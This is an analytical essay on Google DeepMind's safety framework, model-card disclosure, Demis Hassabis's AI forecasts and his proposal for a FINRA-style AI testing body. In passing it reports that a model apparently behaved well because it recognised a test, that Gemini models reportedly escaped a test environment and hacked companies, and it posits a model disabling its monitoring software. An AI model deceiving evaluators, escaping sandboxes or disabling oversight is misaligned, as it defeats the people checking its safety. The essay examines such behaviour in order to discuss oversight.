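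The safeguard rules for misuse apply only to releases outside Google. Staff must protect a dangerous model from theft, but they can keep using and developing it internally. For models that might escape control or greatly speed up AI research, the rules also cover risky uses inside Google, but not further development. So a failed test can delay a product without delaying the next, more capable model. The rules therefore let the company build first and ask questions later, which Hassabis criticised others for doing, as long as it asks them before general release.

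To some extent this is unavoidable, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. But Google could decide in advance which results from one model would make it postpone training the next. Without a rule like that, using the scientific method can make each release safer but can't provide the time that Hassabis says the science needs.

The first critical level for AI research even seems to come too late by design, because a model reaches it when Google has already used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. A great deal therefore depends on the earlier alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and says that humans remain involved even though models are automating some parts of it. Outsiders have little way of checking either finding because the evidence is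 mostly inside the company.

A test can also mislead researchers when the model treats it as a test. Mowshowitz quoted written reasoning in which Argon rejected the idea of hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, on the grounds that Argon would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If a model behaves well because the situation looks like research, its good behaviour tells us much less about what it would do elsewhere. Mowshowitz thought that Argon recognised evaluations much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. Google examined the problem in its report, including whether the model had deliberately underperformed, and looking for flaws in one's own experiment in this way is one of the better signs of scientific practice.

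### Acting before the evidence is clear

Google DeepMind acts on possible dangers before they are proven. It wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 of the Framework that it applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). The tracked level for evading oversight goes further, because a model reaches it when its abilities mean that, without more safeguards, staff "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Staff don't need evidence that the model has tried or would try to do this, so the burden of proof is on whoever thinks it is safe.

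If Hassabis's company takes precautions while the evidence is incomplete, he can't consistently ask others to keep quiet about AI risk until it is complete. He doesn't quite ask for that, but "don't say more than the evidence supports" can easily become that request.

The company's own documents also contain a better way to talk about risk that is both cautious and informative. "We cannot rule out that this model could evade oversight without extra safeguards" refers to a particular model and ability, and a later test could show that the danger is absent. Calling the risk "non-zero" specifies no model or ability and can't be tested in this way. Hassabis could speak as the documents do in interviews without giving a probability.

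The phrase may soon apply to every new model. Mowshowitz observed that various dangers are becoming harder to rule out as models improve. If Google can't rule out the same dangers for each of its next five models, readers will stop learning anything from the phrase. Google would then have to say how close each model had come to posing those dangers and what had changed since the last one.

### The late model card of 2025

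Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but they still hadn't appeared a week later.

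Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release. In the introduction, Google promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In the version dated 9 May, Google replaced that promise with a general remark that model cards may change from time to time. Perhaps Google had decided to put the results somewhere else. The full technical report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) followed on 17 June. Google had said in the April card that this report would come only after the models were generally available, so the June date doesn't obviously break a promise. Google did later publish separate reports of the kind it had promised in April, including one on how Google DeepMind had applied the Framework to Gemini 3 Pro.

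The delay suggests that the launch date mattered more to Google than the documents. It doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, and the company said it hadn't. It is also only weak evidence that Google was hiding something, because the company published the card a few weeks later. But for three weeks people could use what Google called its most advanced model for complex tasks while the safety results stayed private, so anyone worried about the model had to speculate.

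*Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, compared what seven companies had disclosed. On biological and chemical risks, it described the detail from Google DeepMind as moderate and the detail from Anthropic as high, while DeepSeek had reported no tests. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it had no reason to favour Google. A moderate rating is respectable compared with the other companies, but it falls short of what Hassabis's praise of the scientific method would lead you to expect.

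### Whether the 2026 cards came out on time

Google DeepMind's record looks better in 2026, though it is surprisingly hard to check. *Model cards*, the company's public list, gives a single date for each card, which may be when Google first published it or when it last made a change. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after Google published that model's first card, so a late date on the list doesn't prove that a card was late. A card dated no later than the model's release must have been on time, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose card is dated 2 September 2026, the day Google released the model.

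Argon is a more complicated case. Kavukcuoglu announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September, describing it as "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google first gave access to a group of trusted cybersecurity partners because it was worried about what others might do with the model. The list dates the model card to 13 October, the same day Dragan and Popa published Google's post about the safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

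The card was 13 days late if the deadline was the day anyone outside Google could first use the model, but it may well have been on time if the deadline was the wider release to customers. The second interpretation seems fairer, since a limited release to chosen partners is a sensible way to find problems and the Framework allows such releases before a full assessment. But Google was already publicising Argon's record benchmark scores on 30 September, so for the next two weeks the public could read about the model's capabilities but not its possible dangers. Google could have avoided this by publishing a short summary of the safety results with the announcement.

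Google published far more about Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Argon's model card runs to 14 pages and its safety report to 217. Google explained that frontier models are advancing quickly and that handling the risks responsibly requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Google, approved of the length.

But he found the report's contents frustrating, because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively, by measuring Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash on some tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them too readily. If he is right, this is quite a serious fault in a scientific document, though Google could easily fix it by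 comparing Argon with the same earlier models every time.

The published tests are also only part of what Google knows. Accidents can be just as informative. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September report in The Wall Street Journal that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies.

### What outsiders can check

Some outsiders measure Google's models independently. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gives models a difficult test of practical virology. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model it had evaluated to outscore every human expert who had taken the test. Doing well on a test is much easier than making a virus in a laboratory, so this doesn't show that the model could help someone start a pandemic. The result is still important, and the public didn't have to rely on Google for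 it.

Other results are harder for outsiders to repeat. Google's claims about the critical levels concern the model without its safeguards, but ordinary customers get the version with them. If an outside researcher asks for help with a cyberattack and the model refuses, she learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's capabilities. To check Google's claims, she would need the version without safeguards, which Google has good reason not to release to the public.

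Replication therefore depends on Google's cooperation. The Argon report includes sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which is encouraging. Under the Framework, however, the company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and unless a law requires it, the company decides what is appropriate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current rules, concluded that they were an improvement but still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and it called the new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and doesn't name the people or committees who decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

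The Framework also promises less disclosure than Google provided for Argon. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the safeguards don't address, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities. It may also consider telling other organisations, but it doesn't promise to tell the public. There could be good reasons for this, since announcing an unsolved security problem might help attackers. But people who welcome the Argon report are relying on a choice that Google could reverse with its next model.

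### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies couldn't share some research as openly as before. He called this a shame, but understandable.

Hassabis gave the commercial explanation, though he could have given the more flattering one that keeping powerful methods private may also be good for safety. This is some evidence that he doesn't always protect the company's image. He also thought that secrecy slows progress, while people at other leading laboratories had told Albergotti that it hardly does, since employees change jobs so often that companies might as well publish.

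He was talking about research that makes AI more capable, so the remark doesn't show that Google withholds safety findings. But a company would find it hard to keep its methods for building models secret while publishing everything it learns about their dangers, because the two overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. A detailed description of a safety filter would help other companies protect their users, but it would also help attackers get round the filter and competitors copy it.

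Mowshowitz ran into this problem when he read about Argon's safeguards. He wanted more detail and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets. He may be right, but Google would also have a security reason to be vague. A reader of the report can't tell which reason explains a particular omission, or whether the missing detail was embarrassing. Independent reviewers could tell if Google showed them the details in confidence, and they could then say publicly whether the omissions were justified, so the public wouldn't have to rely on Google's word.

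## Criticism of AI hype alongside large claims of his own

Hassabis told Manyika that scientists should be careful about the claims they make for their systems. He has publicly held others to that rule, most notably in four corrections between the spring of 2024 and October 2025. In the same period he said that AI would outdo the Industrial Revolution and help people colonise the galaxy.

### What he corrected, and whether he was right

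In the spring of 2024 Hassabis complained to the Financial Times that the money pouring into AI had brought hype "and maybe some grifting". He compared this with cryptocurrency and said it clouded the science. The comparison was unflattering, since crypto start-ups had attracted nearly $50 billion over 2021 and 2022 but less than $10 billion in 2023, according to Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?* But Hassabis named no company and no false claim, so nobody could show that he was wrong, and his complaint would fit any investment boom because some people exaggerate in all of them.

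Hassabis criticized some of the hype about AI without asking people to expect less of AI in general. Quartz quoted more of his remarks, including that AI was "not hyped enough" in one way and "too hyped" in another, because people were talking about things that were "just not real".

Hassabis next criticized DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had impressed the industry. Many people believed the model had cost less than $6 million to develop, a claim Hassabis called "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He was right about the cost. DeepSeek's technical report had explained that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so the people who repeated it as the full cost were mainly to blame for the mistake.

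Hassabis also said the model contained "no actual new scientific advance", although he thought it was probably the best work to come out of China, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. This claim is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as an advance. Making known methods work much more cheaply may be engineering rather than science, but it can matter just as much to customers. He added that many of the techniques were ones "we invented at Google and DeepMind", according to TMTPost's *DeepMind CEO Praises DeepSeek but Calls Hype Overblown* (2025), so he was claiming credit for Google as well as correcting exaggerated claims about DeepSeek.

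In September 2025, Hassabis said at the All-In podcast's summit that "some of our competitors" were describing current systems as "PhD intelligences", which he called "a nonsense". The systems had some abilities at that level, he said, but could still fail at high school maths or simple counting if a question was phrased a certain way (transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). In *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, Tangermann took this as a rebuke to OpenAI. The criticism was fair, since people with doctorates can be expected to count reliably.

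Two months later Google announced Gemini 3 in a post that Hassabis signed. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) said the model "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning" and cited its scores on two difficult exams. This doesn't contradict what Hassabis said in September, because he had allowed that models had some PhD-level abilities, but few customers would notice the difference between "PhD-level reasoning" and "PhD intelligence". The post also credited the model with solving complex problems across a vast array of topics "with a high degree of reliability", just after reporting a score of 72.1 percent on a test of factual accuracy, although Hassabis had said consistency was one of the things missing.

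In October 2025, Hassabis criticized OpenAI over a claim about the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, had posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked the problems "open" only because he didn't know of papers that solved them, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). The Decoder reported that Weil deleted the post after criticism from Hassabis and others.

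Hassabis was right about the post. The columnist Parmy Olson went further in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), writing that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet." That seems a little harsh, because finding a forgotten solution is useful work, and OpenAI's staff, not the model, described it as something else. Seven months later OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model had solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946, according to Axios' *Demis Hassabis pushes AGI urgency* (2026), so it would also have been a mistake to conclude that AI couldn't solve such problems.

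Hassabis has admitted, in effect, that people who see a system's flaws clearly can underrate it. He said in 2025 that leading laboratories had systems similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held them back because of flaws such as made-up answers. Nobody, he said, had fully understood how much people would get out of them. He concluded that "you can be a bit too close to your own technology" (Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*).

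### Who he was correcting

Hassabis aimed three of the four corrections at competitors. This is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it seems, because almost every company that can make a major claim about AI competes with Google. He also disagrees with people he thinks expect too little of AI, such as Yann LeCun. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis said the only debate about language models was whether they would be a key component of AGI or the only one.

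It would be more informative if he corrected Google. None of the four cases involved a claim by his own company. He may well tone down exaggerated drafts in private, but he signed the Gemini 3 post and could presumably have changed its wording.

At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and that the public was probably detecting that there might be "ulterior motives" behind some of the messaging, such as raising money (McDowell). He was applying the reputational reading to his competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to him too. Alphabet has less need than a start-up to impress investors, which weakens one motive for exaggeration, but it still has to compete for customers and researchers.

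### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

At Stanford, Hassabis made his usual comparison with the Industrial Revolution and said the change would take a decade instead of a century. He multiplied ten times the impact by ten times the speed to get a hundred, which he called "probably an underestimate". He had been more careful in August 2025, when he told the Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger and "maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse noted.

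A change that is ten times as large and takes a tenth of the time happens a hundred times as fast, but the total change is only ten times as large. Checking the forecast requires knowing what Hassabis is measuring. Suppose that the measure is average income and, for simplicity, that the Industrial Revolution doubled it in a century. "Ten times the impact" could then mean at least two things.

- Doubling adds 100 percent to income. Ten times that adds 1,000 percent, so people end up with 11 times what they started with. To get there in ten years, income has to grow at a rate g for which (1 + g)¹⁰ = 11, which is about 27 percent a year.
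- Or there could be ten doublings instead of one. That multiplies income by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and income has to double every year.

Both would be astonishing, but they are very different forecasts. Hassabis gives no measure or starting date for his claim, so he could defend it after almost any outcome.

He told the Stanford audience that he was always a little astounded by economists who asked where AI was showing up in GDP. He answered that it's "10 times the Industrial Revolution" and asked whether they could start planning for it now. The economists were asking for the kind of evidence that would test his comparison, and he replied by repeating it. He does have a point about planning, because GDP figures describe the recent past, and economists who wait for the change to appear in them will have less time to prepare.

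### Forecasts and figures of speech

Some of his other claims are much easier to check. In February 2026 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, which was testing cancer drugs in preclinical studies, would begin clinical trials by the end of the year. He also thought drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient", and expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). He made his most extravagant dated prediction in June 2025, when he said that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis wrote that people had found a way to "make sand think", a reference to the silicon in computer chips.

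| Claim | Date | Can anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isomorphic hopes to start clinical trials by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | Yes, in January 2027 |
| Drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient | February 2026 | Yes, once he says whether he means time or cost |
| AI's benefits for the climate will far outweigh its energy use | August 2025 | Partly, but people would argue about which savings to credit to AI |
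| Colonising the galaxy, "beginning in 2030" | June 2025 | The date is clear, but not what counts as beginning |
| A golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years | February 2026 | Only loosely |
| Ten times the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster | 2025 and 2026 | Not without a measure and a starting date |
| "Foothills of the singularity" | May 2026 | No |
| A way to "make sand think" | July 2026 | No |

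At Stanford he came close to specifying the thousandfold gain when he said he hoped that finding a drug would cost tens of millions of dollars instead of billions, and "maybe single millions". Going from $1 billion to $10 million is a hundredfold improvement, so only the more hopeful figure gets near a thousand. Starting a clinical trial is also far from curing anyone, because most drugs that enter trials never reach patients.

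His expectations about space seem to have become more modest. At Stanford he spoke of travelling to the stars in "the next 10, 20, 30 years", if people got the technology right. Even the earliest of those dates is later than 2030.

Hassabis has earned some trust when he makes bold predictions about science. After DeepMind published its early research on Atari games, he told a staff meeting that they would one day win a Nobel Prize with the technology, according to Mint, and he was right. However, profile writers are more likely to hear about predictions that came true.

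Hassabis can also defend correcting others strictly while making grand forecasts himself. His complaints about DeepSeek's costs, PhD intelligence and the Erdős problems concerned past events or the current abilities of models, while his own largest claims are about the future. It is consistent to think that people exaggerate what today's AI does and underestimate what it will do in ten years. But claims about the future also need evidence, and the peers he called too certain were making forecasts too.

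### His dates for AGI

His forecasts of when AGI will arrive are the easiest to compare with one another. News outlets disagree about some of the earlier forecasts, as The Free Press Journal (2026) noted, so transcripts and direct interviews are the safest sources. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces the forecasts from December 2025.

| Date | What he said | When AGI would arrive | Source |
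| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | "sort of five to 10 years away" | Late 2030 to late 2035 | The Singju Post |
| December 2025 | "like 5 to 10 years away" | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years; "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mint |

Between September 2025 and October 2026, the middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from early 2033 to the spring of 2029. The latest date he now gives is almost a year before the earliest date he gave in September 2025. If he meant each range to cover all the likely dates, at least one range was too narrow.

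His range also narrowed from five years to one. This is surprising from someone who thinks his peers are too certain and says nobody knows what will happen. He may have spoken more loosely than the October figure suggests, since "two to three years" is the profile's paraphrase.

Hassabis gives evidence for bringing the date forward. He told Semafor in May that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were starting to work, that "coding is starting to work properly" and that AI was accelerating areas of science and maths. At Stanford he said several things he had thought were further off had arrived together. He told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". If AI helps researchers work faster, they should solve the remaining problems sooner, so an earlier date makes sense.

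The remaining problems seem to have changed less. In September 2025 he said AI lacked consistency, the ability to keep learning after training, and the creativity to propose a new hypothesis. In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, he still listed continual learning and consistency among the gaps, along with memory and reasoning. Even OpenAI's Erdős result in May wouldn't meet his test for creativity, because Erdős had supplied the question. So the shift seems to be based more on evidence of AI's usefulness and the pace of research than on evidence that anyone has filled the gaps. It would help if he said which gaps he thinks have closed since September 2025.

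"Updating nearer and nearer" should also make a careful forecaster slightly uneasy. A forecaster who expects his next estimate to be earlier should move the date now, because a good estimate includes everything he expects to learn. Several updates in the same direction can still be honest, since the news may keep surprising him. Hassabis made two clear moves between September 2025 and October 2026, both towards an earlier date. If each had been equally likely to go either way, both would be earlier a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a mistake.

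On balance, Hassabis's AGI dates look like honest guesses that he states rather too precisely, not forecasts he has shortened for commercial reasons. In September 2025, when his interviewer mentioned that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman thought AGI was a few years away, he gave a longer estimate and listed what was missing. If he had mainly wanted to promote Gemini, he would have had a reason to match their forecasts. He gave his shortest estimate after he had stopped running Google DeepMind, although he still worked for Alphabet.

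### "A little bit provocative"

After more than two hours of product announcements, Hassabis closed the opening presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor a few hours later that "we debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his views on AGI.

At Stanford that week, he explained that by "the singularity" he meant the era around the arrival of AGI. Under this mild definition, the line adds little to the forecast he was already giving, but most of its audience heard the dramatic word without the definition.

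He also told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and that he had used them partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. "My economist friends, I feel, are still not taking this seriously enough," he said.

Both explanations could be true, because people often choose striking words for things they sincerely believe. He was candid to admit it, and the line doesn't look like an attempt to keep people calm. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, suggested to him that Google's press team might not have been thrilled. But the line also made Google look good, since he was telling an audience that had just watched many product launches that they were seeing the start of a new age. It would have been harder to end the show with a warning about losing control of AI.

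The technology writer Michael Parekh saw the interview as Google's attempt to "draft in the wake" of recent announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI (Parekh, in *AI*). Hassabis did cite Mythos, an Anthropic model that had caught businesses and governments unprepared, as "a good warning shot across the bow". He had both a scientific and a commercial reason to speak out, since the model was new evidence that the world wasn't ready and had also drawn a lot of attention to a competitor.

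The admission makes his other statements harder to interpret, because if he sometimes chooses words for their effect, listeners have to guess how far to discount them. It also weakens his case for speaking blandly about catastrophe. He thinks strong language is justified when people aren't taking AGI seriously and there is little time to prepare. The same argument applies to the danger, which he calls "non-zero". Even if he has better evidence for AGI's arrival than for a disaster, he could describe the possible disasters as vividly as the new age.

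### Curing cancer to change people's minds

Hassabis is open about wanting to improve the public's opinion of AI. In January 2026 Albergotti described growing opposition to AI, with some American politicians campaigning against it and residents organising against data centres. Hassabis told him that one way to combat this was to use AI for breakthroughs in health care, materials and energy, and that the industry "needs to be doing more of that". At Stanford he said that the industry had to demonstrate the benefits and not just talk about them, and that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds".

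So Hassabis himself has expressed the concern for reputation that his critics attribute to him. He was talking about the whole industry's reputation, but Google has as much to lose as anyone if voters turn against AI or towns refuse to host data centres.

There is also a strong innocent reading. Hassabis wanted to use AI for science long before the public had an opinion about it. Google gave away AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins, although he told the Stanford audience that they would have been hugely valuable to keep. By his count, more than three million researchers have used them. The release also brought Google a great deal of goodwill, but a company could buy goodwill for less. Offering results instead of promises is also what you would want from someone who objects to hype. He told the same audience that the public was right to be concerned and that he was too.

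A cure would answer only some of the public's objections. The people Albergotti described were worried about energy prices, emissions and data centres near their homes. A new cancer drug wouldn't lower electricity bills or make a more powerful AI system easier to control. If gratitude for the drug made people less worried about such a system, their opinion of AI would improve, but they would be no safer.

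Hassabis has explained why curing diseases is a poor argument for building AGI quickly. Ideally, he said at Stanford, researchers would have developed AGI slowly in something like CERN, and it might have arrived ten years later. Scientists could have used specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases in the meantime. If he is right, twenty more successes like AlphaFold would be a strong argument for specialised systems, but they would be little help in deciding whether AGI should arrive in two to three years.

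## The July 2026 proposal for a frontier AI standards body

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful AI models before companies release them. He made the proposal in the same essay that argued for cautious optimism, and it is far more specific than anything he said about CERN in Davos.

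He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, oversees it.

### Who would run it and what it would test

Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. AI companies would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class researchers and a lot of computing power.

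Hassabis didn't say who would appoint the independent members, which may matter more than how many there are. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both won the Turing Award, but a board that shared Hinton's views would presumably call for a slowdown much sooner than one that shared LeCun's.

Suppose the plan is in force and an American company has finished a model called Kestrel, which it wants to release on 1 May 2027. The standards body has chosen a set of benchmarks and decided that a score of 70 makes a model "Frontier-class". Kestrel scores 80, so its maker becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages such companies to publish model cards, protect their systems from intruders, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

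On 1 April the company shares Kestrel with the body. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with national security tests, such as whether Kestrel could help someone make a biological weapon. Other tests check for skill at cyberattacks, signs of deception and attempts to get round safety measures. The staff also check that the company watermarks the images Kestrel generates and that Kestrel writes out its reasoning in words people can read. Suppose they find that Kestrel switches off the software that monitors it in 4 of 200 simulated office jobs.

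If the scheme is still voluntary, the company can fix the fault, postpone the launch or release Kestrel on 1 May anyway. If passing has become compulsory, the company can't deploy Kestrel in the American market until the model passes. Hassabis wrote that the compulsory stage "could quickly follow" once the testing had proved "effective and robust", but he didn't say who would decide that it had.

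After the release, the company works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities that turn up. By July the staff have probably replaced some of the tests, since Hassabis wanted updates about every quarter at first and would retire tests that had become too easy. The laboratories would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write "held-out" tests that no laboratory had seen. These matter because a company can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on familiar tests without making it safer.

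The company also makes a smaller model, Kestrel Mini, which scores 60 and needs no review. Hassabis said this exemption would benefit groups such as start-ups and universities, but as he described it, Google's smaller models would be exempt too.

### Gaps in the procedure

Hassabis wrote that laboratories would share models "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger rule. Hassabis may well have meant a full month, but whoever writes the rules will have to specify whether 30 days is a maximum or a minimum.

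The exemption could also become more dangerous over time, because the body would keep updating the thresholds as AI improved. If the threshold were 90 by 2029, a new model as capable as Kestrel would need no review, although a terrorist could do as much with it as with Kestrel. The best argument for letting the threshold rise is that defences may have improved by then. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would be safer, but as capable models became cheaper to build, it would eventually apply to the start-ups that Hassabis wants to exempt.

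The plan requires a model to pass the tests only before deployment, so Kestrel could fail and its maker could still use it internally to build a successor. Google DeepMind's own safety rules have much the same gap. Kahn pointed out the related problem that a country could develop a powerful model for its military and never need access to American customers.

Open-weight models are a harder problem. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, today's dangerous cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. His plan covers open models, but a foreign developer with no business in America would lose little by ignoring it, and people could still download the model. So the plan would have the least effect on some of the models he is most worried about. It would work much better on future proprietary models from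 the big laboratories, which he told Axios would also be dangerous.

### Why he started with America

The proposal starts with a single country, voluntary tests and industry funding, whereas Hassabis's earlier plans all started with international cooperation. He hoped it would lead to shared international standards, and in October he still thought the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026).

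There is a good case for this order, because governments had done little about his international proposals and most of the leading laboratories are American. If foreign companies had to pass the tests to sell in the United States, the American standard might spread without a treaty. Kahn compared this to the way many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines.

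The timing also helped, because on 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that let the federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, though companies could decline (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). So the voluntary 30-day review in Hassabis's proposal wasn't new, but he added a specialist body outside government, a route to compulsory testing and the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

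He could also offer the administration a way out of a difficult situation. In June it had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to initially limit GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". He had spent months briefing the administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before he published the plan, so he wasn't simply reacting to the news.

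Even the federal order was hard for outsiders to assess. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the framework behind the order. Hassabis wanted laboratories to publish model cards, but he didn't say whether the standards body would publish its own results. If it kept them private, the public would still have to rely on the companies' accounts of their models.

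### Who liked it

Hassabis's rivals praised the plan almost immediately. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman also backed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, generally opposes technology regulation but thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Clark was pleased that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Hassabis left open how far the plan would go, so it could appeal to Sacks as a substitute for regulation and to Clark as the beginning of it. Martin Peers of The Information listed the compliments and concluded that they "won't get us far".

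The leaders of the three main laboratories agreed that outsiders should test frontier models, but they disagreed about who should have final authority. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models from the day the agency opened. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, modelled on the IAEA, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis's version would initially demand the least of the companies.

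It was probably also the easiest to get accepted in Washington. Kahn called it "politically astute", because the laboratories would pay for the testing and Trump's administration had repeatedly said that it didn't want to license AI. A plan that the government might accept can be more useful than a stronger one that it would reject. Hassabis's concessions therefore don't show that he wanted weak rules, although a company that did want them would have asked for the same things.

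### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, checks whether they follow them and punishes those that don't. Firms generally have to belong to it if they deal with the public. Much of its power comes from this requirement, which Hassabis's body would lack while membership was voluntary.

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokers' interests ahead of investors'. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement head, said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules.

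It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose obeying a rule costs a firm C a year, and a firm that breaks it has a probability q of getting caught and paying a fine F. A firm that cares only about money will obey when

qF > C, or F > C/q.

If obeying a rule costs a firm $10 million a year and FINRA catches one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter violations. With a $15 million fine, a firm that breaks the rule pays an average of $3 million a year and saves $7 million.

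By this measure, the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would be stronger than a fine. A company that couldn't release its model would lose sales every day until it fixed the problem, and it could hardly hide a release from the regulator. The voluntary stage would be weaker than even a small fine, because a company that refused to take part would lose only the prestige of having its model tested. Hassabis told Axios that being tested was "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That may persuade companies to submit models they expect to pass, but it is less likely to persuade them to submit models they are worried about.

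FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label risky firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It didn't label any firms in the first year it had that power, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms in securities cases, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

The comparison with FINRA also fails in several ways. SLCG could identify risky firms from their records of complaints and past offences. A body that tests new models has to judge them before they have harmed anyone, and a fine paid afterwards would be no use if the harm were a pandemic. FINRA also oversees thousands of firms and can survive offending any of them, while an AI body might depend on three or four. If three laboratories shared the cost equally and one left over a decision, the body would lose a third of its income. A compulsory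 levy would solve this, but a voluntary organisation can't impose one.

Federal oversight would also be difficult to copy. Kahn noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Its expertise is in securities, not biological weapons, so Congress might have to give another agency that authority.

### Would the big laboratories capture it?

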